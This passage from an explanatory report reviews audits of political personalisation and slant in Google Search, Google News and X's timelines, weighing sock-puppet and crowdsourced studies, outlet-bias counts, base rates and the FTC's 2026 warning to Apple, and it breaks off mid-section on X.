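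People on the left and right again got almost all the same outlets, with 97% of the recommended sources the same for all political groups. The articles varied more. On average, about two of a person's five results differed from the five most common results for that search, and for "Theresa May" more than three did. The researchers call this personalisation, but they had no pairs of identical accounts to show how much results vary by chance, so some or all of the variation may be noise. Age and education did not predict the variation, and politics predicted it in only one search.

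That search was for "Jeremy Corbyn", and people further to the right got more results outside the common five. In their conclusion, the researchers describe this as right-wing people being more likely to see negative articles about Corbyn, then the leader of the left-wing Labour Party. The test does not support this, because it counted how many results differed without measuring their tone. When the researchers tested tone, they found no significant relationship between it and political leaning for Corbyn.

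For immigration, the researchers did find that the further right people placed themselves, the less favourable the articles they saw (a rank correlation of −0.227, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). A filter bubble would produce this kind of result, and counting outlets would not have revealed it. But the evidence is weak. With 78 people, a correlation of this size only just passes the usual threshold for significance, which one test in twenty passes by chance when no relationship exists. The researchers tested four search terms against two traits, people's general politics and their view of the subject. In eight independent tests with nothing to find, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

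### Why did Le and colleagues get a different result?

Le and colleagues created pairs of fresh browser profiles, known as sock puppets, and sent the two profiles in each pair to web pages from opposite sides of a political argument. Neither profile needed a Google account, because Google can record a browser's visits through its advertising or analytics code, which many websites carry. Both profiles then searched Google News for the same terms. According to *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (Perreault, Lee and colleagues, 2024), these were partisan terms about immigration. The results differed by a statistically significant amount and tended to favour the side whose pages the profile had visited. This means an effect probably exists, though it may not be large.

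The part of Google News examined cannot explain the disagreement, since Nechushtai and her colleagues also studied search results. Signing in cannot explain it either, since it should increase personalisation. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) found more personalisation on ordinary Google Search for people who were signed in, but on Google News the people who had been asked to sign in got the same outlets.

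The training is a better candidate. The artificial profiles had visited only one side's pages, whereas Maria's history also includes recipes, football scores, her bank and some articles from outlets that Tom reads, so any signal of her politics is much fainter. The profiles' partisan browsing was also recent, and *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* classes the audit as a short-run experiment. Google might respond to a burst of one-sided browsing but barely to years of mixed browsing. The British researchers checked for an effect of ordinary reading habits and found none. Guardian readers, for instance, did not get a significantly larger share of Guardian articles than other people did. But the researchers relied on people's own accounts of what they read, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

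Paired profiles also reveal slight shifts that could be hidden by other differences between real volunteers. *More of the Same* had about 57 conservatives per search term, too few to reliably detect a gap of five points.

The topic may have played a part, since Le and colleagues' searches and the one British result on tone both concerned immigration. It cannot be the whole explanation, because when 425 Americans searched for "immigration" in 2019, the liberals and conservatives among them got nearly the same outlets. That search term was broad, however. On any given day, a few big stories will match "immigration" better than anything else. A more specific phrase may match many minor articles about equally well, which would leave more room for a reader's history to determine the order.

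Finally, *More of the Same* counted only outlets, so it would have missed any shift from one article to another within the same newspaper.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. The most plausible reading is that Le and colleagues found a real effect of a strongly one-sided browsing history on Google News search. The crowdsourced audits would then show that this effect was too small among ordinary readers to change which outlets most of them saw, at least in the top few results.

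### How far do these results apply today?

These audits predate the current versions of Google's personalised sections and the option for readers to name preferred sources. The American searches date from 2016 and 2019, and the Australian ones ended in July 2022.

These audits are most useful for the situation they tested, in which two people search Google News for the same words. The same pattern appeared in several countries over six years and with different methods, so it would be surprising if Google now sent Democrats and Republicans to entirely different outlets for a search such as "immigration". The selection of outlets that users share can change quickly, though. Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis noted in the Columbia Journalism Review that Fox News hardly appeared in the 2016 results but was among the most prominent outlets by 2019. Browsing history may also affect results. *Digital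 Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search engines on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, found that it changed Google's results, although the audit tested ordinary search and not Google News.

The old results are a poor guide to the "For you" section and to Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile app. A search term narrows the choice to articles on one subject. A feed has no search term, so it depends more on the reader's past behaviour. In an experiment in the mid-2010s, researchers trained a signed-in account for about eight hours on sports websites and ESPN articles, then ran 32 searches on Google News from that account and from an untrained one. Both got identical results every time. But in "Suggested for You", the personalised section of the time, two accounts with an interest in sport and different amounts of recent activity shared only one to three stories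 out of ten.

Part of that gap may be noise, because the researchers did not measure how much the section varied between identical accounts. Personalising sport is also less controversial than personalising politics. Even so, the suggestions appeared to reflect a reader's history and the search results did not, so a study's conclusion about Google News could depend on which of the two it examined. Such a section would separate Maria from Tom by party if the software treats their politics like an interest in football, but the searches of 2016 to 2022 cannot show whether it does.

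Preferred sources make a new audit harder to interpret. If researchers recruited real people and found more liberal outlets in Democrats' results, they would need to know which outlets each person had selected before attributing the difference to Google's algorithm. They could instead give artificial accounts the same preferred sources but different reading histories, and compare both the "For you" section and the search results. Any consistent political difference would come from what Google had inferred from those histories.

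## On Google Search, does partisan news come from the ranking or from the reader?

The audits of Google News recorded only what the service showed people. Researchers studying ordinary Google Search have also recorded what people typed, which results they clicked and which news sites they visited without going through Google. This lets them look for the step at which Maria's news starts to differ from Tom's.

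### Two windows on the same computer

Robertson and colleagues first examined the ranking. In their audit after Trump's inauguration, a browser extension ran the same searches simultaneously in two windows on each of 187 volunteers' computers. One was an ordinary window and the other used Chrome's private "incognito" mode, which does not use the volunteer's cookies, the small files that let Google recognise a browser. The extension searched for 21 terms, such as "Donald Trump", "liberal" and "Putin", and then for the phrases Google suggested after each. Because both searches ran on the same computer at the same time, location and timing could not explain a difference between their results.

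The size of the difference varied with the search term, the date, and the volunteer's politics and use of Google's services. This variation alone does not show a filter bubble, because results can differ between readers without favouring each reader's politics. Robertson and colleagues scored the outlets by which party's voters share them and found little evidence of a bubble. But only 22% of the volunteers, about 41 people, viewed Trump favourably, so the audit could have missed a small partisan shift in the results shown to his supporters.

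Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, and the lean also varied with the search term and the type of item, such as an answer box. The researchers accounted for position by averaging the scores from the top down to each rank, then averaging those averages. If a page has three news links that score −0.4, 0 and +0.4, in that order, the simple average is 0. The running averages are −0.4, −0.2 and 0, so the weighted score is −0.2. If the order is reversed, the weighted score is +0.2.

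On Google's pages, this weighting moved the average score to the right because the more left-leaning results were lower down, but the pages did not necessarily lean right overall. Petrova (2026) reported in *Google search results on immigration lean slightly positive* that, in a Swedish audit of searches about immigration, the links as a whole were slightly favourable to immigration, but Google tended to put neutral sources first.

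### What people saw, clicked and visited

Those volunteers' browsers ran searches that researchers had chosen. Robertson and a partly new team instead recorded the searches people made for themselves around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Nature, 2023). Participants stated their party in a survey and installed an extension that saved the first page of results whenever they used Google. The study recruited 1,021 people, according to Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, though not all supplied usable search pages. Northeastern University reports that the published analysis of results pages covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

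The researchers measured three things for each person:

- Exposure was the news on the results pages, weighted by position as in the earlier audit.
- Follows were visits to a site straight after a search. In 2018 the researchers took these from Google's own log of clicks, and in 2020 from a record of which browser tab was active.
- Overall engagement was every visit to a news site in the browser's history, however the person got there.

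They gave each news site a slant score, again based on which party's voters share it, and averaged the scores for each person. The partisan gap is the average for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats. The table lists the gaps from the 2022 preprint and, for comparison, pairs of outlets whose scores differ by about the same amount.

| What the researchers scored | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 | Outlets a similar distance apart |
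|---|---|---|---|
| News in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 | Washington Post and New York Times (2020 gap) |
| Results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 | Newsmax and InfoWars (both gaps) |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 | Fox News and Breitbart (2020 gap) |

The comparison points to readers' choices, because Google ranks the results before anyone clicks. If Maria and Tom clicked without regard to the outlet, the gap in slant between the sites they clicked on would, on average, be about the same as the gap between the results they saw. Instead, it was about 70% wider in 2018 and more than twice as wide in 2020. It was wider still across all their browsing, much of which did not start from a search. Strong partisans saw a more similar set of outlets on Google than they chose for themselves. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 election, also concludes from earlier research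 that search engines can make people's news sources more diverse.

Even the widest gap, between strong Democrats and strong Republicans in all their browsing in 2018, is less than a quarter of the 0.868 that separates the New York Times from Fox News on this scale. Most people on both sides evidently spent much of their news time on outlets near the middle. The gaps were smaller in 2020, but that is not good evidence of a trend, because the researchers recruited the 2018 and 2020 participants differently and changed how they measured follows.

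The evidence that readers choose partisan news is also stronger for Republicans. After allowing for the wording of searches, strong Republicans followed results that were further right than the ones independents followed, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ reliably from independents in what they followed, although they visited more left-leaning sites overall. This may be because Google mostly returned large national outlets, which Democrats share somewhat more than Republicans do. Republicans who wanted a conservative outlet would then have had to look for one instead of clicking on the top results, as Democrats could.

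Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020, sites the researchers classed as unreliable appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's results pages but made up 1.86% of the news visits in their browsing. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of those visits. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable sites than independents did, but Google did not consistently show them more of these sites.

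### What the three gaps leave open

These results support the claim that Google's ranking added little to the partisan gap at the time people searched. They do not show where people's preferences came from. Someone may click on Fox News because they have always liked it, or because Facebook, television or years of earlier search results made it familiar. The usual reading of the results, given in the title of Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online*, is therefore broader than the data support.

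Search terms raise a similar difficulty, because a reader's past choices can shape them. Suppose Tom reads about "illegal ballots" on a conservative site and types the phrase into Google. He gets pages that use the phrase, clicks on one and picks up the words for his next search. Those words affect his results even if Google would give Maria exactly the same page for the same search.

The researchers tried to separate the influence of Google's ranking from that of the reader by scoring the wording of each person's searches on nine statistical dimensions and including those scores in their models. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the models included the wording. This suggests that the wording mattered more than the ranking. However, if Google's earlier results or suggestions had influenced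 how people worded their searches, controlling for wording would also have removed some of Google's influence.

The unadjusted gap reflects everything that could make the two parties' results differ, including their search terms, their locations and any personalisation, and it was still small in both years. So if searching creates a feedback loop, it had not made the outlets shown to the two sides very different. In a study of searches during the 2018 midterm elections (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2020), Democratic and Republican voters chose different search terms but got a similar selection of mainstream sources, according to the summary in *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025).

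Even when outlet scores differ little, the articles or the text on the results page could differ more. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, compared web pages with their snippets, the short extracts Google shows under each link. The snippets were generally more partisan than the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning searches. Someone who reads only the results page may therefore get a more partisan impression than the outlet scores suggest.

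Participants over 65 saw more right-leaning results than those under 25 in both years, and in 2020 the difference remained after the adjustment for wording. The study cannot show why, because the extension only saved the pages people saw and did not repeat their searches in a private window. The study also covered only desktop computers, although many people search on their phones.

### 150 artificial readers

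*Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) compared 150 artificial users who had different online histories but entered the same search terms. Fifty were Democrats, 50 were Republicans and 50 had no party, with two from each group in each of 25 American cities. The researchers ran them from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021, which covered the election, the Capitol riot and Joe Biden's inauguration.

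The bots did not sign in to Google, but websites could recognise each one by its own combination of hardware and software settings, and each had an internet address in its assigned city. Each partisan bot was assigned ten sites from the 100 most distinctive of one party's supporters, judged by the links in their tweets about the 2018 midterms. It visited three to five of these a day, along with a few popular sites chosen without regard to party. It also ran searches typical of its side, such as "clean energy" for Democrats. Every day, all 150 bots then ran the same election-related searches, which the researchers took from Google's lists of trending terms.

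The results differed more than most earlier audits would suggest. The researchers compared every pair of pages with the Jaccard index:

J = number of sites on both pages / number of different sites on either page

The average J was 0.58. Two pages that list eight sites each and share six have J = 6 / (8 + 8 − 6) = 0.6, so a typical pair of bots disagreed on about two results in eight. Delays between searches do not explain the disagreement. Even when two bots searched within 36 seconds of each other, a similar index that also counts the order of the results averaged only 0.61. But no two bots were identical, so the audit does not show how much of the difference was chance.

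Some of it came from browsing history. The more often a bot had visited its favourite sites, the more of them appeared on its first page of results, as the 2022 version, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, reports. Yet this produced almost no difference between the parties. The appendix that Matter and Hodler (2024) released with the article counts how often each outlet appeared in the election searches:

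| Outlet | Democratic bots | Republican bots | Non-partisan bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5,484 | 5,625 | 5,756 |
| New York Times | 5,406 | 5,608 | 5,511 |
| Washington Post | 3,090 | 3,181 | 3,190 |
| NPR | 1,867 | 1,944 | 1,998 |
| Fox News | 523 | 544 | 543 |
| HuffPost | 145 | 121 | 140 |

Republican and Democratic bots both saw CNN about ten times as often as Fox News. HuffPost, a liberal site, was the only outlet in the table with a noticeable gap that fits a filter bubble. Democratic bots saw it more often than Republican bots did, but it rarely appeared for either group.

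Google's preference for familiar sites did not become a preference for partisan ones because most of the partisan sites the bots favoured were too obscure to reach the first page. The familiar sites that moved up were mainly popular and fairly centrist, and the bots, unlike real people, visited those at random. If Democrats read the New York Times more than Republicans do, the same preference could show them more of it. The bots could not reveal this effect, but the human participants' results would have included it, and the partisan gap in what they saw was small.

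### Why location mattered more than party

Google's results differed more clearly by the bots' city than by their party. Bots in Democratic cities such as San Francisco and Chicago got more liberal results than bots in Republican ones such as Wichita and Oklahoma City, regardless of their party. Matter and Hodler describe the evidence of ideological segregation as strong between cities and limited within them. The differences were small on their scale, which runs from −100 (most liberal) to +100 (most conservative). The appendix plots the effects for the first half of the study on axes that run only from −5 to +5.

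Local news sites accounted for most of this difference. Google showed people in Wichita more Wichita outlets, and those outlets scored further right. Moving to Wichita would therefore change the slant of Tom's results more than becoming a Democrat would. This is personalisation by location, whereas a filter bubble would depend on his past behaviour. The 2022 version compares this to when people bought whichever newspaper was widely read where they lived.

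The scores may also exaggerate how different the local news was. The researchers averaged five measures of each site's ideology, and three of these depend on who shares or trusts the site. Because most San Franciscans are Democrats, a San Francisco television station will score as liberal if its viewers share its stories, even if it covers the election exactly as a Wichita station does. When the researchers used each measure separately, the results pointed broadly the same way but varied in size.

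### Searches in 2024

Makhortykh and colleagues audited Google and Bing before the 2024 US election, using automated agents in different states to run searches about Democrats, searches about Republicans and neutral searches. The slant of the results varied with the subject of the search, while location and time had limited effects on the ordinary links. Boxes such as Google's news block varied more between states and over time. The smaller role of location is hard to compare with the 2020 finding because the two audits used different searches and measures. The 2024 audit did not give its agents partisan reading histories, so it did not test whether a reader's politics affect the results.

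*Digital Gatekeeping* compared bots with different reading histories. In spring 2024, its researchers placed bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Some first visited 20 news pages, either about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or about subjects such as films and recipes. The bots then ran identical searches on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Results varied more for searches about the conflict than for searches such as "how to tie a tie", and they varied most between locations.

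Browsing history changed the results on Google and DuckDuckGo, although neither company says it uses browsing on other websites to rank them. Yahoo, which says it does, showed the least effect. A bot that had read about Gaza got different results from one that had read about recipes, which is evidence that Google responds to what people read. But the bots' histories did not differ in political sympathy. To find out whether Google also responds to which side people take, researchers would have to give one bot pro-Israeli pages and another pro-Palestinian ones, then run the same searches from the same city.

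## Does Google News favour left-leaning outlets for everyone?

American conservatives often complain that Google promotes liberal outlets to everybody, just as people on the left complain that X promotes the right. Similar results for both parties are evidence against a filter bubble, but they don't rule out a slant that everybody sees. Matter and Hodler's Democratic and Republican bots, for instance, both saw far more of CNN than of Fox News. A service can also create bubbles without being slanted overall. If Google gave some users only liberal outlets and others only conservative ones, both groups would be in bubbles, but the service as a whole could still be balanced.

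Researchers look for a filter bubble by comparing different readers' pages. To find a lean that every reader sees, they have to compare those pages with what Google would show if it favoured neither side, which is much harder to establish.

### Counting the outlets

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, studied the "Top stories" box in ordinary Google Search, which at the time showed three articles. Every day from 30 October to 30 November 2017, they picked serious news stories trending on Google and chose one popular search term for each, such as "Rex Tillerson". A program ran each search once a minute for 24 hours in a browser with no history. They collected results for 224 searches, some repeating a term from an earlier day, and counted an impression each time an article appeared in the box.

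Twenty of the 678 outlets received 52.1% of the impressions, and CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post alone received 23%. The researchers classified the outlets using scores based on the stated politics of the Facebook users who shared them. Left-leaning sources received 62.4% of impressions, right-leaning sources 11.3%, and sources without a score 26.3%. Even if every unscored source leaned right, the left would still lead by 62.4% to 37.6%.

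*Google News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) covers 218 articles that AllSides collected from the Google News homepage between 17 and 30 November 2025. Outlets that AllSides rates Left or Lean Left supplied 73% of the articles, centre-rated outlets 25%, and right-rated outlets 1% (two or three articles). Fox News was the only right-rated outlet among the 32 that appeared.

AllSides' *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026) describes a steady increase in the left-rated share, from 61% in 2022 to 63% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. But AllSides also rated more outlets over those years. In 2023, 15% of the homepage articles came from outlets it had not rated, according to AllSides' *Google News*, compared with 1% in 2025. Excluding unrated articles, the left-rated share was 74% in both years (63 / 85 in 2023 and 73 / 99 in 2025). The apparent rise since 2023 may therefore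 come from more complete ratings rather than any change at Google. The fall in right-rated articles, from 6% to 1%, remains after this correction, though the later figure depends on those two or three articles in a single fortnight.

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and technology companies, has a longer series of counts. Its staff record the top 20 stories on Google News at about 8:30 each morning and look up each outlet's AllSides rating, according to *314-11* (2026), published on the group's own site, NewsBusters. In February 2026 they counted 314 stories from left-rated outlets, 162 from centre-rated outlets and 11 from right-rated outlets. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) reports that over twelve months, 4,283 of 6,317 stories (68%) came from left-rated outlets and 239 (4%) from right-rated ones. The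 MRC emphasises the ratio between these two counts, 18 to 1, which leaves out the 28% of stories from centre-rated outlets.

The MRC's year of data makes it unlikely that AllSides happened to pick an unusual fortnight. But both groups use the same ratings, so the MRC's data isn't an independent check on which outlets are left-wing.

### Who decides what counts as left?

In 2018 PJ Media, a conservative blog, reported that liberal sites supplied 96% of Google's news results for "Trump". The fact-checking site PolitiFact pointed out that the blog used a chart that labelled the three big broadcast networks, the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN, NPR and USA Today as left. With those labels, almost any list of widely read American news would look overwhelmingly left-wing.

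AllSides uses a more careful method. It asks people across the political spectrum to rate articles without knowing which outlet published them, and combines their ratings with reviews by a politically mixed panel. Critics still object from both the left and the right. Issues & Insights (2026) complains that the company treats the BBC, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal's news pages as centrist, and concludes that Google's lean is worse than AllSides reports. Conwebwatch, in *The MRC vs. Google*, thinks AllSides is biased to the right and finds it laughable that the Associated Press counts as left.

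The left share depends most on where raters draw the line between Centre and Lean Left. In 2025, Lean Left outlets accounted for 61 of its 73 percentage points. A rater who moved them all to the centre would describe the homepage as 12% left, 86% centre and 1% right. Few people would go that far, but even a modest shift in the boundary could change the left share greatly. It would not explain why right-rated outlets are so rare.

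The ratings also apply to whole outlets, although Braghieri and colleagues found that most of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet. On 17 November 2025, CNN and the BBC had nearly identical headlines on the homepage about the death sentence for Bangladesh's former leader, Sheikh Hasina. AllSides counted CNN's article as left and the BBC's as centre. The next day, a New York Times report on an internet outage also counted as left. Outlet ratings can also inflate the count of right-leaning stories. The MRC's right-rated stories for February include some from The Bulwark, which the MRC itself calls "anti-Trump". Counts of outlets therefore show which newsrooms Google sends readers to, but only roughly how partisan the articles are.

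### How many left-leaning articles are there to choose from?

Even with perfect labels, counting the articles Google shows would not show whether it favours left-leaning outlets. If those outlets publish more news, they will appear more often even when articles are picked at random. Auditors have to compare the outlets' share of the page with the base rate, their share of all the articles Google could have picked.

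Suppose 1,000 articles are eligible for the homepage and Google shows 100 of them, 73 from left-rated outlets. The table compares two possible base rates.

| | 70% of eligible articles are left-rated | 45% of eligible articles are left-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Left-rated articles shown | 73 of 700 (10.4%) | 73 of 450 (16.2%) |
| Other articles shown | 27 of 300 (9.0%) | 27 of 550 (4.9%) |
| Chance of a left-rated article relative to others | 1.16 times | 3.3 times |

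If 73% of the articles on the Google News homepage come from left-rated outlets, Google has hardly favoured those outlets if they published 70% of the articles it could choose from, but has favoured them heavily if they published 45%. AllSides and the MRC report the homepage share but not this base rate, so their counts are consistent with either case.

Trielli and Diakopoulos estimated a base rate for their searches by finding articles on the same subjects from the same weeks in GDELT, a database that monitors news sites around the world. Left-leaning sources had published about 2.2 times as many of these articles as right-leaning ones. In Google's Top stories box, left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones by 3.2 to 1, so a left-leaning article was roughly 1.4 times as likely to reach the box as a right-leaning one. The researchers concluded that Google slightly exaggerated an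 existing lean in the supply of news.

"Slightly" is fair for the number of articles but understates the difference in how long they stayed in the box. Left-leaning articles appeared for about 175 minutes on average and right-leaning ones for about 102, calculated by dividing the study's impressions by its article counts. Left-leaning sources had 5.5 times as many impressions as right-leaning sources, well above the 2.2 ratio in the supply of articles. Some of this gap may reflect Google's preference for fresh articles, which helps large newsrooms that update their coverage all day. The supply ratio is also uncertain, because 84% of the articles in GDELT came from sources with no political score.

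*Opening Up the Black Box* (Lurie and Mustafaraj, 2019), another audit of the box, tracked 48 political search terms in the autumn of 2018. Eleven of 1,125 publishers accounted for 46% of appearances, and Fox News ranked third, behind CNN and The Hill. The number of different stories a publisher had in the box almost perfectly predicted its total appearances (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). The two numbers were bound to rise together, because the researchers counted only stories that had already reached the box, so the correlation does not show that Google rewards volume. Comparing outlets is more useful. Fox News had 5.1% of both the stories and the appearances, while CNN had 5.9% of the stories and 8.7% of the appearances.

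In NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026), the MRC used a different baseline, comparing the outlets that aggregators promoted with the 50 most-visited news sites in the United States. This baseline measures what Americans read rather than what publishers produce, so it tests whether Google's selection matches the public's. But the two are not independent, because Google helps determine which sites people visit. Trielli and Diakopoulos estimated that an article in the middle position of the Top stories box for an hour would get 15.5% more visits from Google. This influence should make the list of popular sites look more like Google's choices. If conservative sites are still more common among the popular sites than among those Google promotes, the baseline probably understates how far Google departs from readers' tastes.

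### Can ranking by quality explain it?

Google may also favour qualities that are more common among left-leaning outlets. Nechushtai and Lewis wrote in The Conversation that people tend to see the five outlets that dominated the 2016 audit of Google News as centre-left. If such outlets also do more original reporting and have larger staffs, a ranking that rewards those qualities could lean left without taking politics into account.

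The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* describes a test of this explanation. The magazine's journalists searched Google's news tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, from a politically centrist part of Kansas and using a browser with no history, and collected 175,000 links. They built a statistical model to predict each site's share of the links from how much it had published on the subject, its popularity on social media, and measures of its accuracy and reputation, such as fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes and a poll on trust. If Google favoured the left, left-wing sites should have received more links than the model predicted, and right-wing sites fewer.

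The magazine found no such pattern. The New York Times got many links, but about as many as the model predicted, and Fox News got more than predicted. Most far-right sites did badly because of their low trust scores, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site. Results for individual searches did lean, with the New York Times appearing more than expected for "Trump" and Fox News for "crime". The magazine attributed this to Google promoting stories that attract many clicks.

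The result depends on whether the model measures quality fairly. The Economist acknowledges that if fact-checkers and Pulitzer judges are partisan, the model is too. A conservative who thinks Pulitzer judges favour liberal newspapers would say the model used one bias to justify another, while someone who trusts the judges would say it correctly adjusted for quality. Data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what a news service ought to reward. The Economist also tested the news tab in 2018, when right-leaning outlets may have fared better than they did on the Google News homepage in 2025.

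### Google's reply

In the summer of 2026, the MRC accused Google News and Apple News of hiding critical stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. It had found at least 104 such stories in right-leaning outlets and 13 in left-leaning ones, but none in its morning samples. Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories* reported that a Google spokesperson called the claims "totally false". The spokesperson objected that the MRC had checked only once a day from a single account, while Google News updates all day and adapts to the reader's interests and location. Google also says that its systems choose the stories without editors.

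Dan Schneider, a vice-president of the MRC, compared the daily check to a periodic blood test and said his researchers had seen no meaningful change at other times of day. This is a reasonable defence of the yearly totals, because a morning sample would mislead only if right-leaning outlets regularly did much better later on, and AllSides got a similar result at a different hour. AllSides also counted only three sections that it describes as the same for every user, which answers much of the objection about personalisation. Personalisation could explain the MRC's totals only if Google showed other readers far more conservative outlets. The audits of Google News search found nothing like that, although they did not cover the homepage.

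Google's objection is much stronger against the claim about El-Sayed. A critical story could have appeared at noon and disappeared by the next morning, or Google could have shown it to readers in Michigan but not to the MRC's account. Neither the report nor Schneider showed that Google had considered any particular story and rejected it.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

The argument reached the US government in February 2026, through Apple. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing sources and suppressed right-wing ones. According to the FTC's notice, Ferguson warned that technology companies may break the law if they promote or suppress articles because of their perceived politics and one of these conditions also holds:

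- The practice is inconsistent with the company's terms of service.
- It goes against what consumers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it is a material omission.
- It causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh.

The notice announces a warning, not a charge or a penalty, and it names only Apple. The reasoning could extend to Google News, since Ferguson referred to "Big Tech companies" in general. His evidence came from the New York Post and the MRC, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart* (2026) noted that he did not identify any specific term that Apple had broken.

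Ferguson accepted that the First Amendment prevents the FTC from requiring a company to select news to suit an ideology. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued in MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation* that the letter itself might be unconstitutional if it was an attempt to force Apple to publish certain material. Republicans still took up the issue. In April, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, shared coverage of the AllSides findings and wrote of "left-wing bias rampant on Google News", the Dallas Express reported. On 30 November the MRC's president, David Bozell, asked Ferguson to investigate further, but this request also concerned Apple (Cornelio, 2026, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*).

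Any case against Google on these grounds would face the base-rate problem. Ferguson's test requires that a company favour articles because of their perceived viewpoint, but a ranking based on speed, volume and original reporting could produce the same totals without regard to viewpoint. The FTC would need evidence of how Google ranks articles, or a comparison showing that conservative articles do worse than liberal ones that are equally fresh, original and relevant.

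## Does X show people more of their own side?

During the 2024 US election campaign, X showed accounts that followed Democrats extra posts from left-leaning accounts they did not follow, and showed accounts that followed Republicans extra posts from right-leaning ones. Both groups saw more posts from their own side than accounts that followed both parties did. It is less clear whether X's software makes a feed more one-sided than the user's own follows would. Audits since 2020 have produced different results, partly because they compared the feed with different things.

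### More accounts and fewer links, 2020 to 2023

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, ran eight sock puppets on Twitter from 10 April to 11 May 2020. They drew a random sample of 10,000 from about 20 million accounts that followed members of Congress, and sorted it into four left-leaning and four right-leaning communities. For each community, they set up one puppet to follow the same accounts as the real user whose follows overlapped most with those of the other members. Twice a day, a program saved the first fifty posts from each puppet's ranked timeline and the first fifty from its chronological one.

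Over the month, the average puppet saw posts from 663 different accounts in its chronological timeline and 1,169 in its ranked one. In the ranked timeline, 55% of posts came from accounts the puppet did not follow. Ranking cut the share of posts that linked to other websites from 51% to 18%.

The political mix seemed narrower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Accounts that reached both left-leaning and right-leaning puppets, or that were influential on both sides, supplied 31% of the chronological posts but 18% of the ranked ones. The share fell for seven of the eight puppets and rose from 5% to 9% for the most right-leaning one.

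Bandy and Diakopoulos read this as a slight echo chamber effect, but some of it may come from how they labelled accounts. They counted an obscure account as partisan if only one side's puppets saw it, so they labelled BroadwayWorld, a theatre news service, "niche left". The ranked timelines contained many more obscure accounts, so more of them would have reached only one side by chance, even if the software had ignored politics. The researchers scored news sites more directly, by which party's voters share them, and found no similar effect. Sites with politically moderate audiences supplied 60% of the news links that left-leaning puppets saw in each timeline.

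Three years later, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, studied real users. A browser extension recorded the timelines of 463 French volunteers in March and early April 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The researchers compared these timelines with everything that the accounts each volunteer followed had published:

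amplification = (share of a group's posts that appeared / share of all followed accounts' posts that appeared − 1) × 100%

Suppose the accounts a volunteer follows publish 1,000 posts, and 100 of them (10%) appear on her screen. Left-wing accounts wrote 400 of the posts, and 48 of those (12%) appear. Twitter has then amplified the left-wing accounts by 12 / 10 − 1, or 20%.

For volunteers on the left, the result looked like a filter bubble. Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left volunteers. Moderately left-wing volunteers saw 21% more of the accounts that shared their politics and 31% less of the right-leaning accounts they followed. Centre-right volunteers, by contrast, saw 24% less than expected of accounts close to their own views and 88% more of accounts further to the right. These estimates are rough because there were only 33 centre-right volunteers, and the 95%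 interval for the 24% reduction runs from 3% to 44%. The researchers had too few far-right volunteers to draw conclusions about them.

These figures cover only accounts the volunteers followed. About 37% of the posts in their timelines came from other accounts, whose politics varied more than those of the followed accounts (the variance was 32% higher). Far-right posts were about four times as common among these additions as among posts from accounts that left-wing volunteers followed. Twitter's ranking of followed accounts therefore narrowed the political mix for people on the left, but the posts it added from other accounts widened it.

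### A week of each timeline

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed which timeline people saw on X. In November and December 2023 they recorded a week of ordinary use by 243 American users. Their browser extension then restricted each person's home page to the ranked For You timeline for one week and the Following timeline for another, in random order. Before starting, the researchers registered a prediction that For You would contain more like-minded and more extreme news than Following, but they found that it contained less like-minded and less extreme news.

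To measure how far news matched a person's politics, they multiplied two numbers:

congruence = reader's ideology × outlet's slant

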